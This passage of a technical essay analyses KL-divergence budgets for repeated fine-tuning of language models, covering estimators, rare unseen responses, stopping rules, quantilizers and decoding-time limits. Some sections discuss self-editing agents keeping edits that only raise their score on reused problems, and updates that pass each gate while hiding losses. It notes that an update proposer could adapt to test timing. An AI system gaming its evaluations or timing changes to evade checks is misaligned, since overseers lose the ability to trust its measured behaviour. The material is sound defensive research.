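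In principle, a team can correct for older responses by weighting each one by how much likelier it is under the current model than under the model that wrote it. Shah and colleagues point out that these weights have high variance for long responses, so generating new responses is usually better. Amini and colleagues find that the estimate in common PPO code is lower than the true value by the divergence between the current model and the slightly older copy that wrote the responses. That gap may be small within a round, but a team can avoid it at the end of a round by generating new responses from the current model.

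Length limits lower the estimate. If generation stops after 256 tokens, the sum leaves out any divergence that later tokens would have added. Discarding unfinished responses can lower it further. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) describes a training method that skips the KL term for responses that reach the maximum length. That may be reasonable in a loss, but it can distort an estimate of total divergence. If a tenth of responses reach the limit and average 30 nats, while the rest average 8, the overall average is 10.2 nats, and leaving out the unfinished responses reduces it to 8. The sum should also include the token that ends a response, since training can change when a model stops.

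Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another can make the estimate too high or too low. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose the current model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and π0 gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.37 nats, but if the team samples at a temperature of 0.5 and scores at 1, k1 averages 0.56. If the current model's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and π0's are 0.9 and 0.1, the true divergence is 0.31 nats, but the same mismatch gives an average of 0.15. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens cause similar errors. To measure the divergence at the temperature its product uses, a team has to apply that temperature both when sampling and when scoring the two models.

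Some methods average over tokens instead of responses. *KDRL* (2025), for example, divides the summed estimate by the total number of tokens in a group of responses. Multiplying by the average length recovers the average total per response. This conversion fails if the program first averages within each response. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.01 nats per token and another has 900 tokens at 0.05. Their totals are 1 and 45 nats, which average 23. Averaging the two per-token figures and multiplying by the average length gives 15, which is too low because the longer response also diverged more per token.

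Software can also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues note that responses usually come from vLLM, a program built for fast generation, while separate training software computes the gradients. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. If a team takes the current model's probabilities from one program and π0's from the other, a consistent discrepancy of 0.002 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 500 tokens. Scoring both models with the same program removes most of this error. The responses still come from the generation program's version of the model, but the team can check how much that matters by averaging the log difference between the two programs' probabilities for the sampled tokens. This average estimates the divergence between the two versions and should be close to zero.

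### Measuring the total after a round

A team can avoid most of these problems with a fixed routine.

1. Choose a set of held-out prompts that represents how people will use the model, and keep the settings the same from round to round. For a given number of responses, one response to each of many prompts gives a more precise average than several responses to each of a few.
2. Generate new responses from the finished model at a temperature of 1, with no exclusion of unlikely tokens. Set a generous length limit and keep the responses that reach it. If the next round begins by generating responses anyway, the same ones can serve both purposes, provided the prompts and settings are suitable.
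3. Run the current model and π0 over every response in the same software at the same precision. Count only tokens that the model wrote, including the end-of-response token, and leave out the prompt and any padding.
4. For each response, add up the log-ratios of the chosen tokens and, separately, the exact next-token divergences. Average each set of sums over the responses to get k1 and RB.
5. Use RB as the main estimate and k1 as a check. Both estimate the same total, so a gap several times larger than chance would explain suggests a bug or a mismatch between sampling and scoring.
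6. Calculate the standard error from the spread of the per-response sums, not from individual tokens, because tokens in the same response are not independent. If there are several responses to a prompt, average them first and use the spread between prompts.
7. Record the estimate in nats per response with its standard error, the average length, the share of responses that reached the limit and the largest individual log-ratios.

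## What can a sample not rule out, and how should a stopping rule allow for it?

A sample of responses can show with high confidence that a model has exceeded its divergence budget. Showing that the model has stayed within the budget requires further assumptions, because responses too rare to appear in the sample may account for much of the total divergence.

### Why the uncertainty is lopsided

The asymmetry comes from the ratio π0(y|x)/πk(y|x), which k3 also uses and which averages at most 1 over the current model's responses. Since the ratio is never negative, it can exceed 20 in at most one response in 20, or its average would be above 1. The same reasoning works for any other number, and the ratio exceeds e^t exactly when the log-ratio is below −t. So, for responses from πk,

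P( log-ratio < −t ) ≤ e^−t

At most one response in about 150 can have a log-ratio below −5, and at most one in 22,000 can be below −10. Together, the responses below −t lower the average by at most (t + 1)e^−t nats, which is 0.0005 nats when t is 10. A team therefore needn't worry that very negative log-ratios missing from its sample make the true total much lower than its estimate.

The upper tail has no such limit. If the current model writes a response once in 1,000 tries, the response's log-ratio grows without limit as π0's probability for it approaches zero. A log-ratio of 100 would add 0.1 nats to the total, and one of 10,000 would add 10 nats, which is the whole budget in the earlier example. A specific 500-token string of nonsense would have a log-ratio of about 10,000 if π0 gave each of its tokens a probability of one in 500 million.

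A sample can also give too high a reading, by containing more than its share of responses with high log-ratios. But if the true total is low, such responses must be rare, so a team can test whether a model has broken its budget. One way is to treat the responses as a series of bets. The team starts with a stake of 1 and, after each response, multiplies it by

1 + λ (S/B − 1)

where S is the response's RB estimate (the sum of its exact next-token divergences), B is the limit in nats and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stake at risk. If the true total is B or less, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. Suppose the limit is 10 nats and λ is one half. If every response came to 14 nats, each would raise the stake by a fifth, and the stake would pass 20 after 17 responses. The team can check the stake after every response without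 weakening the guarantee. Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, develops a method of this kind that gives a lower confidence bound on the average, even when the variance is infinite.

A theorem in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) seems at first to rule out using samples to guarantee that a KL divergence is large. Even when all the probabilities under one distribution are known, no method that works for every distribution can use N samples from the other to guarantee that the divergence is above log N, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples. For mutual information, a KL divergence that measures how much two quantities reveal about each other, the limit with samples alone is 2 log N + 5, or about 19 nats.

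These limits don't apply to a budget check, because the team can calculate both models' probabilities for every response it samples. In the steady-drift example, a few hundred responses are plenty to show that the total is far above 6.9 nats.

The idea behind the proof carries over, but it limits the opposite claim, that the total divergence is low. McAllester and Stratos mix a small share, 1/N, of one distribution into another, and point out that N samples have at least a one-in-four chance of including nothing from the added part. If a model within its budget is changed to write something π0 would almost never write, on average once in every N responses, a sample of N responses will show no trace of the change at least a quarter of the time. The total divergence can nevertheless be arbitrarily high. Knowing both models' probabilities for the sampled responses does not help with the responses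 missing from the sample.

No one can estimate an average with guaranteed confidence without knowing something in advance about how widely the values can spread, such as a limit on their variance. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) traces this result to Bahadur and Savage in 1956. Without such knowledge, a test that approves over-budget models at most 5 percent of the time can't be relied on to approve any compliant model more often than that.

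Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, which limits how large the log-ratio can be, but this bound is too loose to be useful. Suppose π0 never gives a token a probability below e^−25. A 500-token response then has a log-ratio of at most 12,500 nats. If a team samples 500 responses and sees none with an extreme log-ratio, such responses could still make up as much as 0.6 percent of the model's output, at 95 percent confidence, and add up to 75 nats to the total. Reducing that to 1 nat would take about 37,000 sampled responses with no extreme ones.

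### When a rare response stays out of sight

In the earlier rare-response example, round one raised one response's probability from e^−100 to 0.001, making the true divergence 0.09 nats. If a team samples 500 responses, there is a 61 percent chance that the sample misses this one. In that case, the plain average, k1, is −0.001 nats, because every other response has become 0.1 percent less likely, and the calculated standard error is zero. If the response appears once, which happens 30 percent of the time, k1 is 0.19 nats, twice the true value.

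The negative estimate suggests that the sample is missing something, but in a real model the ordinary variation between responses would hide such a small discrepancy. The team would need about 3,000 responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing the rare response at least once, and about 100,000 to estimate the divergence to within 10 percent.

RB can sometimes detect a response that never appears in the sample. Suppose the trained model differs from π0 only at the first token. The token that begins the unseen response has probability e^−100 under π0 and 0.001 under the trained model, and the rest of the response follows with certainty. Every response starts from the same prompt, so RB compares the two models' probabilities for that token every time and returns the correct 0.09 nats from any single response.

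RB does little better than k1 if the surprise is spread over the whole response. Suppose the response has 100 tokens and π0 gives each a probability of 1/e. The two models then give the first few tokens almost the same probabilities. More than 95 percent of the divergence arises after the first ten tokens, but only about one response in 960 begins with those ten. A sample of 500 responses has a 59 percent chance of containing no such response, in which case RB would miss nearly all of the divergence.

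RB therefore detects departures that are one token away from text the model commonly writes. Re and colleagues found the same weakness when they used next-token probabilities to estimate how often GPT-2 writes particular words. Averaging over just the next token reduced the variance by less than 1 percent, because it helps only when the text already matches the target up to its last token. Calculating the probability that the model would complete the whole phrase worked far better. With 4,000 samples, this gave estimates for phrases of seven or more tokens that hadn't appeared in 4 million ordinary samples.

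This remedy requires the team to name the phrase in advance, and other methods for rare events also need a target named in advance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which take too much computation to estimate by plain sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use signals from inside the model to periodically move sampling effort toward unfinished responses that look likely to reach the target event. A team can use such methods to check for dangers it has thought of, such as instructions for making a weapon, but total divergence also includes changes that nobody has anticipated.

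### Prompts that nobody tried

The prompts are a sample too. Suppose training has moved the model 300 nats from π0 on one prompt in 1,000 and left it unchanged on the rest. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37 percent chance of including none of the affected ones.

Even perfect measurement wouldn't solve this problem, because the affected prompts add only 0.3 nats to the average, and the model would stay well within a 10-nat limit. But someone who asks mostly about the affected subject would get answers that have almost nothing in common with π0's. A team can reduce this risk by setting separate limits for the most important groups of prompts, such as medical questions or requests for dangerous help, and by recording the highest divergence on any single prompt as well as the average.

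A team may also be able to predict what larger samples of prompts would contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each prompt would produce a given undesirable behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry. The highest probability they observed grew predictably with the number of prompts, and they could forecast it for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A team could try to forecast the highest divergences per prompt in the same way. Whether those grow as predictably is untested, and the forecast would be of little use for prompts unlike any in the sample.

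### The largest ratio

Max-ratio divergence is even harder to check than KL divergence, because it depends entirely on the single response with the largest log-ratio. After round one of the rare-response example, it is 93 nats, but the 61 percent of samples that miss the rare response contain no log-ratio above zero.

Researchers in differential privacy face the same problem because the standard measure of privacy loss is a max-ratio divergence. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* that, without assumptions, no algorithm can estimate this divergence from samples alone, however low the required precision and confidence. For any algorithm that eventually stops, they can construct a case where the largest ratio belongs to an output too rare for the algorithm to find.

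Their result assumes that the tester can't see any probabilities, but a team comparing two of its own models can calculate them for any response, so it can search for responses with high log-ratios. The max-ratio divergence must be at least as large as the highest log-ratio the team finds. But the team can't search every response, so it can't rule out a larger one.

Gorla and colleagues show that reliable estimates become possible if similar outputs always have similar probabilities. That assumption is reasonable for the random noise used to protect numerical data but poor for text, where changing one word can make a response millions of times less likely. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, conclude that either the verifier must accept a weaker guarantee or the algorithm's owner must provide more information or access. For language models, the practical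 alternative to verification is to enforce the max-ratio limit while the model generates responses.

### Accepting or rejecting a round

A sample can't prove that a model is within its KL budget, so any rule for accepting a round rests on assumptions, which the team should state. The team should also keep the old model unless the evidence favours the new one.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Its rule is to adopt a change only if the estimated gain is still positive after subtracting an allowance for measurement error. The equivalent for a divergence budget is to accept a round only if an upper confidence bound on the divergence is below the limit.

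Suppose the limit is 10 nats and the team samples 1,000 responses, whose log-ratios have a standard deviation of 4.5 nats. The standard error is 0.14 nats. For a 5 percent chance of accepting a model that is exactly at the limit, the team should add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate before comparing it with the limit, so the highest estimate it can accept is 9.77 nats.

This calculation assumes that the sample shows how widely the log-ratios vary, which isn't true in the rare-response example. A team can add a rough allowance for what it hasn't seen. Suppose it assumes that no response has a log-ratio above 300 nats, and none of its 1,000 sampled responses has one above 60. Then, at 95 percent confidence, responses above 60 nats make up at most 0.3 percent of the model's output and add at most 0.9 nats to the divergence. This lowers the highest acceptable reading to 8.87 nats, although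 each of the two bounds now has a 5 percent chance of error. The 300-nat limit is a guess, but stating it at least lets others challenge it.

### Spreading the permitted error over the run

If each round has a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance over ten independent decisions about models at the limit is 40 percent. A stopping rule should therefore set a permitted chance of error for the whole run and divide it among the rounds. This works even when later rounds depend on earlier ones, because the chance of any mistake is never more than the sum of the chances of each. Cai and colleagues use this to guarantee that the gains from successive changes accumulate.

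If the team knows how many rounds it will run, it can divide δ, the permitted error for the whole run, equally among them. If it doesn't, it can give attempt k a share of δ/[k(k+1)], as Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. These shares add up to no more than δ, however long training continues. The table applies both schemes to the example of 1,000 responses, with a total error of 5 percent and no allowance for unseen responses.

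| Attempt | Equal share of ten | Highest reading accepted | Share with no fixed end | Highest reading accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 9.64 nats | 2.5% | 9.72 nats |
| 2 | 0.5% | 9.64 nats | 0.83% | 9.66 nats |
| 3 | 0.5% | 9.64 nats | 0.42% | 9.63 nats |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9.64 nats | 0.045% | 9.53 nats |

The stricter thresholds take up at most about a quarter of a nat over ten attempts, much less than the allowance for unseen responses. A team with limited resources should therefore worry more about rare responses than about the number of rounds.

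The guarantee also depends on how the team conducts each test. Wu and colleagues require the team to choose the candidate model and the test's share of the allowed error before looking at any new data. A failed attempt still uses up its share, and restarting the program must not reset the count. Otherwise, a team could keep retraining until a model passed by chance. If every attempt produced a model exactly at the limit and each test had a 5 percent chance of error, 20 attempts would give a 64 percent chance of at least one wrong acceptance. A team also cannot add responses after a failed test and recalculate the same bound, although the betting test does allow repeated looks at the data.

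Wu and colleagues tested their rule on 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds, in which a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical method. When the program adopted every change that looked better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5 percent of runs included at least one change that made no improvement. When it used a confirmation test and divided the allowed error among the tests, no run included such a change, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change at the 5 percent level without dividing the error also produced no mistakes and used slightly fewer evaluations. The experiment is therefore better evidence for confirming changes on new data than for dividing the error.

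### New prompts and lucky readings

A team should draw new prompts for every decision, because reusing prompts lets it tune training to them, even by accident. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) demonstrates this problem with small language-model agents that edited their own instructions and kept any edit that raised their score on the same 40 problems. When one edit was truly useful, 30 to 42 percent of the edits they kept brought no improvement on new problems. When no real gain was available, they still kept 13 to 21 useless edits per run. A betting test on each edit kept almost none of these, but its guarantee covers each decision separately, not the whole run.

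Wu and colleagues prove that a team can draw prompts at random from the same pool each time, even if some repeat, as long as it fixes the candidate before each draw. A pool of 50,000 held-out prompts would be enough for many rounds of 1,000, but the conclusion would apply to that pool and not necessarily to the prompts users write.

Choosing between checkpoints creates a similar problem. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true divergence of 10.2 nats, and each reading has an independent standard error of 0.14 nats. The lowest of the ten readings will be about 9.98 nats on average, so the checkpoint with the lowest reading will often seem to be within the limit. The team should use one set of prompts to choose a checkpoint and another to decide whether to accept it.

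Wu and colleagues give a real example from training an image classifier. In the second round, they chose the best of three candidates, which appeared to be 0.428 percentage points more accurate than the current model. On 25,000 new draws from a separate pool of images, it was 0.016 points less accurate, and the rule rejected it.

### When every round passes

A long series of passed tests can hide a decline, even if no test makes a statistical error. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a simple construction. A program has to solve 20 tasks, and an automatic gate gives it a point for each task it solves within a time limit. The first version solves all 20 but takes too long, so it scores zero. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly and stop solving another that it used to solve slowly. The score rises by one each time, so the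 gate accepts the update. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 20 to 10.

The construction involves no deception, and the gate measures the score correctly in every round, but the losses happen beyond its time limit. A divergence check can miss increases in the same way, because it covers only a limited number of prompts, responses, and tokens per response. If it stops at 256 tokens, for example, a round that lowers divergence before that point and raises it afterwards will pass.

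Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the test small in each round for speed, but occasionally repeating it with a much larger limit. In their example, a longer time limit immediately reveals the tasks the program has lost. For a divergence budget, a team might sample 1,000 responses after every round and 50,000 after every fifth, with a longer length limit and a wider range of prompts for the larger sample. A response the model writes once in 1,000 tries would appear about 50 times in the larger sample. At the rate estimated earlier, scoring that sample with π0 would take about an hour on one GPU, plus the time to generate it.

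A failed large test casts doubt on every round since the last large test passed, because the smaller tests may all have missed the same change. The team should therefore keep the last model that passed a large test, so that it can go back to that model. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast hidden losses can grow if whatever proposes the updates can adapt to the timing of the large tests, so it seems wise to make that timing unpredictable.

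## If the budget is kept, what does it guarantee?

Even if a team knows the total divergence exactly and has kept it within the budget, a budget on KL divergence gives little protection against rare harm. A model 10 nats from π0 can do something in 76 percent of its responses that π0 would do once in a million responses. A limit of 10 nats on max-ratio divergence would hold the same behaviour to at most 2.2 percent of responses. Quantilizers get their guarantee from a limit of this kind.

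### The quantilizer's guarantee

Let c(y) be the harm that a response y does, in any unit, with zero as the minimum. A quantilizer that keeps the best-scoring fraction q of π0's responses has an expected cost of at most 1/q times π0's. The proof takes two lines:

1. The quantilizer makes each response it keeps 1/q times likelier and drops the rest, so πq(y) ≤ π0(y)/q for every y.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all responses gives Eq[c] ≤ E0[c]/q, where Eq and E0 are averages under the quantilizer and under π0.

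MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced work by Taylor, then a research fellow there, gives figures for this. Sampling from the top 10 percent does at most 10 times as much harm as relying on the trusted distribution, and sampling from the top 1 percent does at most 100 times as much.

The proof holds for every non-negative cost function, so nobody has to know in advance what the harm is. This is its main advantage, because a developer who could write down every harm could subtract it from the reward instead. The cost can't be negative because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality in the second line.

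The second line applies to any model whose max-ratio divergence from π0 is at most B, so any such model has an expected cost of at most e^B times π0's. The converse also holds. If a model satisfies this bound for every cost function, its max-ratio divergence from π0 is at most B, because the bound must hold for a function that assigns a cost of 1 to one response and 0 to all others. The model can then be at most e^B times as likely as π0 to give that response. A max-ratio limit and the quantilizer's guarantee are therefore equivalent. MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy with this guarantee. It gives the highest-scoring responses as much extra probability as the limit allows before moving on to the next best.

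The guarantee is only relative to π0, so it is worth little if π0 is itself dangerous.

### What a KL budget allows

Let p be the probability that π0 produces some kind of bad response, and s the probability that the current model does. Sorting responses into "bad" and "other" throws away detail, which can't increase the divergence between two models. A KL budget of B nats therefore implies

s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)] ≤ B

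The left-hand side contains the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s, with a minus sign, and that entropy is at most log 2. It also contains a small positive term, (1 − s) log[1/(1 − p)], which we can drop. This leaves

s log(1/p) ≤ B + log 2

If an event has a one-in-a-million probability under the starting model, log(1/p) is 13.8. The simple formula limits its probability after training to at most 12.3 percent for a 1-nat budget and 77.4 percent for a 10-nat budget. Solving the first inequality exactly lowers these limits to 9.5 and 76 percent.

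These bounds are the lowest possible, because some models reach them. If training raises the probability of every bad response by one factor and lowers the probability of every other response by another, the model's divergence equals the left-hand side of the first inequality. The final model in the rare-response example was one of these models.

KL divergence allows such large changes because it averages the log of the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the starting model's. A model that raises the probability of an event from one in a million to 9.5 percent has made it 95,000 times as likely, but the natural log of 95,000 is only about 11.5, and fewer than a tenth of the responses contribute that value to the average.

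Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and takes the log afterwards:

D₂(π‖π0) = log Σ π(y)²/π0(y) = log E[ π(y)/π0(y) ], with y drawn from π

A few enormous ratios therefore weigh much more heavily. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a budget of B nats on this measure keeps s at or below √(p × e^B). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives the formula for any order α other than 1:

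D_α(π‖π0) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ π(y)^α π0(y)^(1−α)

Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence as its order α approaches 1, and max-ratio divergence as α grows without limit. The table shows the highest probability that each kind of budget allows for an event that π0 would produce once in a million responses.

| Budget | Limit on KL divergence | Limit on Rényi divergence of order 2 | Limit on max-ratio divergence |
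|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.0003% |
| 4.6 nats | 38% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |

The three limits differ just as much in the expected cost they allow. Suppose the event does a million dollars of damage and nothing else does any, so π0 costs one dollar per response on average. A budget of 1 nat allows an average cost of $95,000 if it is on KL divergence, about $1,300 if it is on the order-2 divergence, and $2.72 if it is on the max-ratio divergence.

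A KL budget of log(1/p) or more gives no protection against an event that has probability p under the starting model, because the model could produce that event every time and stay within the budget. For a one-in-a-million event, that budget is 13.8 nats. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the better reward models showed their advantage between 50 and 200 nats, and a budget that large would not protect against even an event with a probability of 10^−20. A KL budget would have to be about 0.0004 nats for the whole response to match a 1 percent quantilizer on the one-in-a-million event, which would rule out almost any useful training.

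These are worst cases. If most of a model's divergence comes from a change in tone, its dangerous answers may be as rare as they were in the starting model. But a team can't tell from the KL figure alone whether that has happened.

A KL budget gives a stronger guarantee against a particular long text than against a broad category of harm. A 10-nat budget guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1 percent only if its probability under π0 is below about 10^−437. A specific 500-token passage can easily be that improbable, since this takes an average surprisal of only about 2 nats per token, but a broad category such as bad medical advice is never that improbable.

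Order-2 Rényi divergence is harder to estimate than KL divergence because it depends even more on rare responses with high probability ratios, which makes it less practical as a compromise. Sampling can't certify a limit on the maximum ratio either, so a team that wants that stronger guarantee has to enforce the limit.

### How much reward a budget can buy

KL budgets are better suited to limiting changes in an average. Mroueh assumes that the rewards of π0's responses are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance σ². Then for any other model π,

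| average reward under π − average reward under π0 | ≤ √( 2σ² KL(π‖π0) )

The proof starts from a general inequality. For any t > 0, t times the gain in average reward is at most the KL divergence plus the log of E0[exp(t(R − E0[R]))]. The sub-Gaussian assumption limits that log to at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the t that minimizes the bound gives the square root.

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times as many nats. The steady-drift example reaches the limit exactly, since ten rounds moved the average by 10 standard deviations with a total divergence of 50 nats, and √(2 × 50) is 10. Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on how π0's rewards are distributed. If the rewards have somewhat heavier tails, the limit rises by a term proportional to the divergence.

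The same inequality limits losses, and it holds for any quantity, including what people really want. If true quality is sub-Gaussian under π0, the average true quality of a model within a 10-nat budget can be at most 4.5σ below π0's. This is a weak guarantee, especially for rare harms, where σ is much larger than the standard deviation. A one-in-a-million event has a standard deviation of 0.001, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.19.

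Mroueh also derives tighter ceilings from Rényi divergences of orders between 0 and 1. These need an extra fact, which is how widely the rewards vary under the trained model. At the two ends of the range, the results combine into

gain ≤ √( 2 × the smaller of σ0² KL(π‖π0) and σπ² KL(π0‖π) )

where σ0 describes the rewards under π0 and σπ the rewards under the trained model. For example, suppose training moves the average score from 0 to 2 and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The first term alone gives a ceiling of 2.76, and the second brings it down to 2.22, much closer to the true gain of 2.

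This refinement helps explain why training often gains less than √KL would allow, but it doesn't make a budget safer. Rényi divergences of order below 1 never exceed KL divergence, and they can stay finite when the trained model produces outputs that π0 could never produce. A limit on them would therefore protect less than the same limit on KL divergence, while a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 would protect more.

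Mroueh treats the true reward separately. Suppose the proxy reward overestimates the true one, and the overestimate grows at least in proportion to divergence, at some rate δ. The gain in true reward is then at most

√( 2σ² KL(π‖π0) ) − δ KL(π*‖π0)

where π* is the model that would result from training on the true reward with the same penalty. The subtracted term would account for the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. But the formula is a ceiling on the gain, so it can't show that the true reward stays above any particular level. A team also couldn't calculate δ without knowing the true reward.

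### Stopping a chain of refreshed rounds

Refreshing the anchor removes the limit on total divergence, and a budget puts one back. In the idealised case, we can say exactly what the team gets in return. As Shu and colleagues showed, K exact rounds for the same reward R are equivalent to a single round anchored to π0 with a penalty of β/K, which gives

πK(y) ∝ π0(y) exp( K R(y)/β )

Call the single-round penalty λ, and let B be the total divergence of πK. Because πK is the best solution for λ, every other model π satisfies

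average R under π − λ KL(π‖π0) ≤ average R under πK − λB

If the chain stops when its divergence from π0 reaches B nats, no model within that budget has a higher average reward than the final model, πK. A fixed anchor with the right penalty would have produced the same model. In this ideal case, refreshing the anchor adds no risk beyond that of the divergence from π0.

Refreshing can still make training much more practical, because each round samples from a better model. Shu and colleagues compare the chance of finding a useful response with and without refreshing, for the same number of samples. Suppose π0 gives a correct answer once in a thousand tries, correct answers earn one point more than wrong ones, and β is 1. By their formula, 100 samples from π0 have a 9.5 percent chance of including a correct answer. With 20 samples in each of five rounds, and each round solved exactly, the chance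 is 81 percent.

Rounds of equal size use different amounts of the budget. In the steady-drift example, a team with a 10-nat budget would accept the fourth round, which brings the total to 8 nats, and reject the fifth, which brings it to 12.5. The team could then repeat the fifth round with β raised from 1 to about 2.1, which would bring the total to 10 nats.

If the team retrains the reward model between rounds, the exponents add up:

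πK(y) ∝ π0(y) exp( [R1(y) + R2(y) + … + RK(y)]/β )

The final model is the best one within the budget for the average of all the reward models, not for the latest, which is presumably the most accurate. Suppose the first reward model gives 2 points too many to answers that flatter the user, and the next two score flattery correctly. With β at 1, flattering answers are still 7.4 times as likely, relative to other answers, as they should be after all three rounds. To correct this, a later reward model would have to score flattery 2 points too low, or the team would have to train again from π0 using only the corrected reward model.

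Real training does not solve any round exactly. In the exact solution, two responses to the same prompt with the same total reward have the same log-ratio. A neural network generalises from the responses it has trained on, so it can also raise the probability of others that no reward favoured, as ordinary DPO did in Gorbatovski and colleagues' toy problem. A team could roughly gauge the error by plotting the log-ratios of sampled responses to one prompt against their total rewards. The wider the scatter around a line of slope 1/β, the further training has departed from the exact solution.

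If the measured total is still within B, the limits on bad events hold, because they apply to any model within the budget, however it was trained. But the model may no longer be the best one available at that distance. The team also loses the max-ratio limit that exact training gives when rewards have a finite range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 1, for example, four exact rounds would give a limit about as strict as that of a quantilizer that keeps the best 1.8 percent.

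Shu and colleagues bound the effect of inexact rounds on reward. They compare the sequence of models with any fixed alternative and show that each round's error adds one term to the possible shortfall in reward. The error depends on how much less likely the round makes the alternative's responses than an exact solution would. If a round moves 1 percent of the model's probability to nonsense, the error is at most about 0.01 nats, no matter how unlikely the nonsense was under π0, but the total divergence could rise by many nats. A low error therefore means that the reward will be close to what was expected, but the team still has to measure the total divergence.

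### Enforcing the limit during generation

A team can also leave the trained model as it is and control what it writes. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, meant to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books. The method combines a capable "risky" model that may have memorised such books with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. In the main experiment, the risky model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and the safe one was TinyComma, with 1.8 billion.

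The user chooses an allowance of k nats per token. For each new token, the program does the following:

1. It calculates both models' probabilities for the next token.
2. It adds k to the allowance left over from earlier tokens.
3. It finds the distribution closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within the available allowance. This is a weighted geometric mean of the two, with just enough weight on the safe model to meet the limit.
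4. It samples a token and subtracts the divergence it used.

By the chain rule, a response of up to T tokens has a KL divergence of at most kT from the safe model. This limit holds for every prompt, including untested ones. The program also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like something the risky model has memorised. To enforce a divergence budget, a team could use its latest model as the risky one and π0 as the safe one. He et al. suggest that any trusted model could serve as the reference, but their experiments are about copyright and don't include this case.

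Because the budget applies along every response, the method protects against long copied passages much better than the total suggests. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of e^−3, or 5 percent, and the budget is 1.5 nats per token, or 300 nats for the whole response. A 300-nat limit on KL divergence alone would let the model produce the passage half the time. But this method also limits the total divergence along the passage itself to 300 nats. If that total is spread evenly, each token's probability can rise from 5 to 70 percent, and the chance of producing all 200 tokens is about one in 10^31. Spreading it unevenly only lowers that chance.

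The budget gives no such protection against a harmful choice that takes one token. After 100 tokens on which the two models agree, the program has 150 nats of unused allowance. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to nearly one takes only 13.8 nats, so the allowance is more than enough when the dangerous part of an answer is a single "yes".

He and colleagues also describe a max-ratio version, which fixes this weakness if the allowance is small. It caps each token's probability at e^a times the safe model's, where a is the available allowance, and scales up the risky model's other probabilities so that the total remains 1. The caps multiply along the response, so no response can be more than e^(kT) times likelier than under the safe model, and the quantilizer's guarantee holds by construction. In their experiments, this version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency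 than the KL version, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

If the budget is large, the factor is still too large to be a useful guarantee. At 1.5 nats per token over 200 tokens, it is about 10^130. Limiting it to 100, as a 1 percent quantilizer does, would allow only 0.023 nats per token.

### Sampling from the starting checkpoint

Rejection sampling enforces a max-ratio limit without calculating any divergence. The program draws a response from π0 and accepts it with a probability that depends on the response, for example on its reward or on how much the trained model prefers it. If it rejects the response, it draws another. Let A be the overall chance that a draw is accepted and a(y) the chance for a particular response y. The program then produces y with probability

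π0(y) a(y)/A ≤ π0(y)/A

since a(y) can't exceed 1. No response becomes more than 1/A times likelier, and 1/A is also the average number of draws. The protection therefore has a simple price. A developer who accepts only the best 1 percent of responses needs 100 draws on average and has a 1 percent quantilizer. A max-ratio limit of 10 nats allows 22,000 draws.

Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of guarantee. The program can't choose a response it hasn't drawn, and the chance of drawing y at least once in n tries is at most n × π0(y). This bound holds however the program chooses among the n, so even a badly flawed reward model can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model. For the best of 100, the max-ratio divergence is at most 4.6 nats. Mroueh's formulas give upper bounds of 3.9 nats for the order-2 divergence and 3.6 nats for the KL divergence.

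A developer could save the compute spent on repeated draws by training a model to imitate the selected responses. But the model could depart from the selected distribution in ways that no sample would show, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

### What the protection costs

A max-ratio limit gives up surprisingly little average reward compared with a KL budget of the same number of nats. If π0's scores are normally distributed, we can compare the best model under a KL budget with the quantilizer, the best model under a max-ratio limit.

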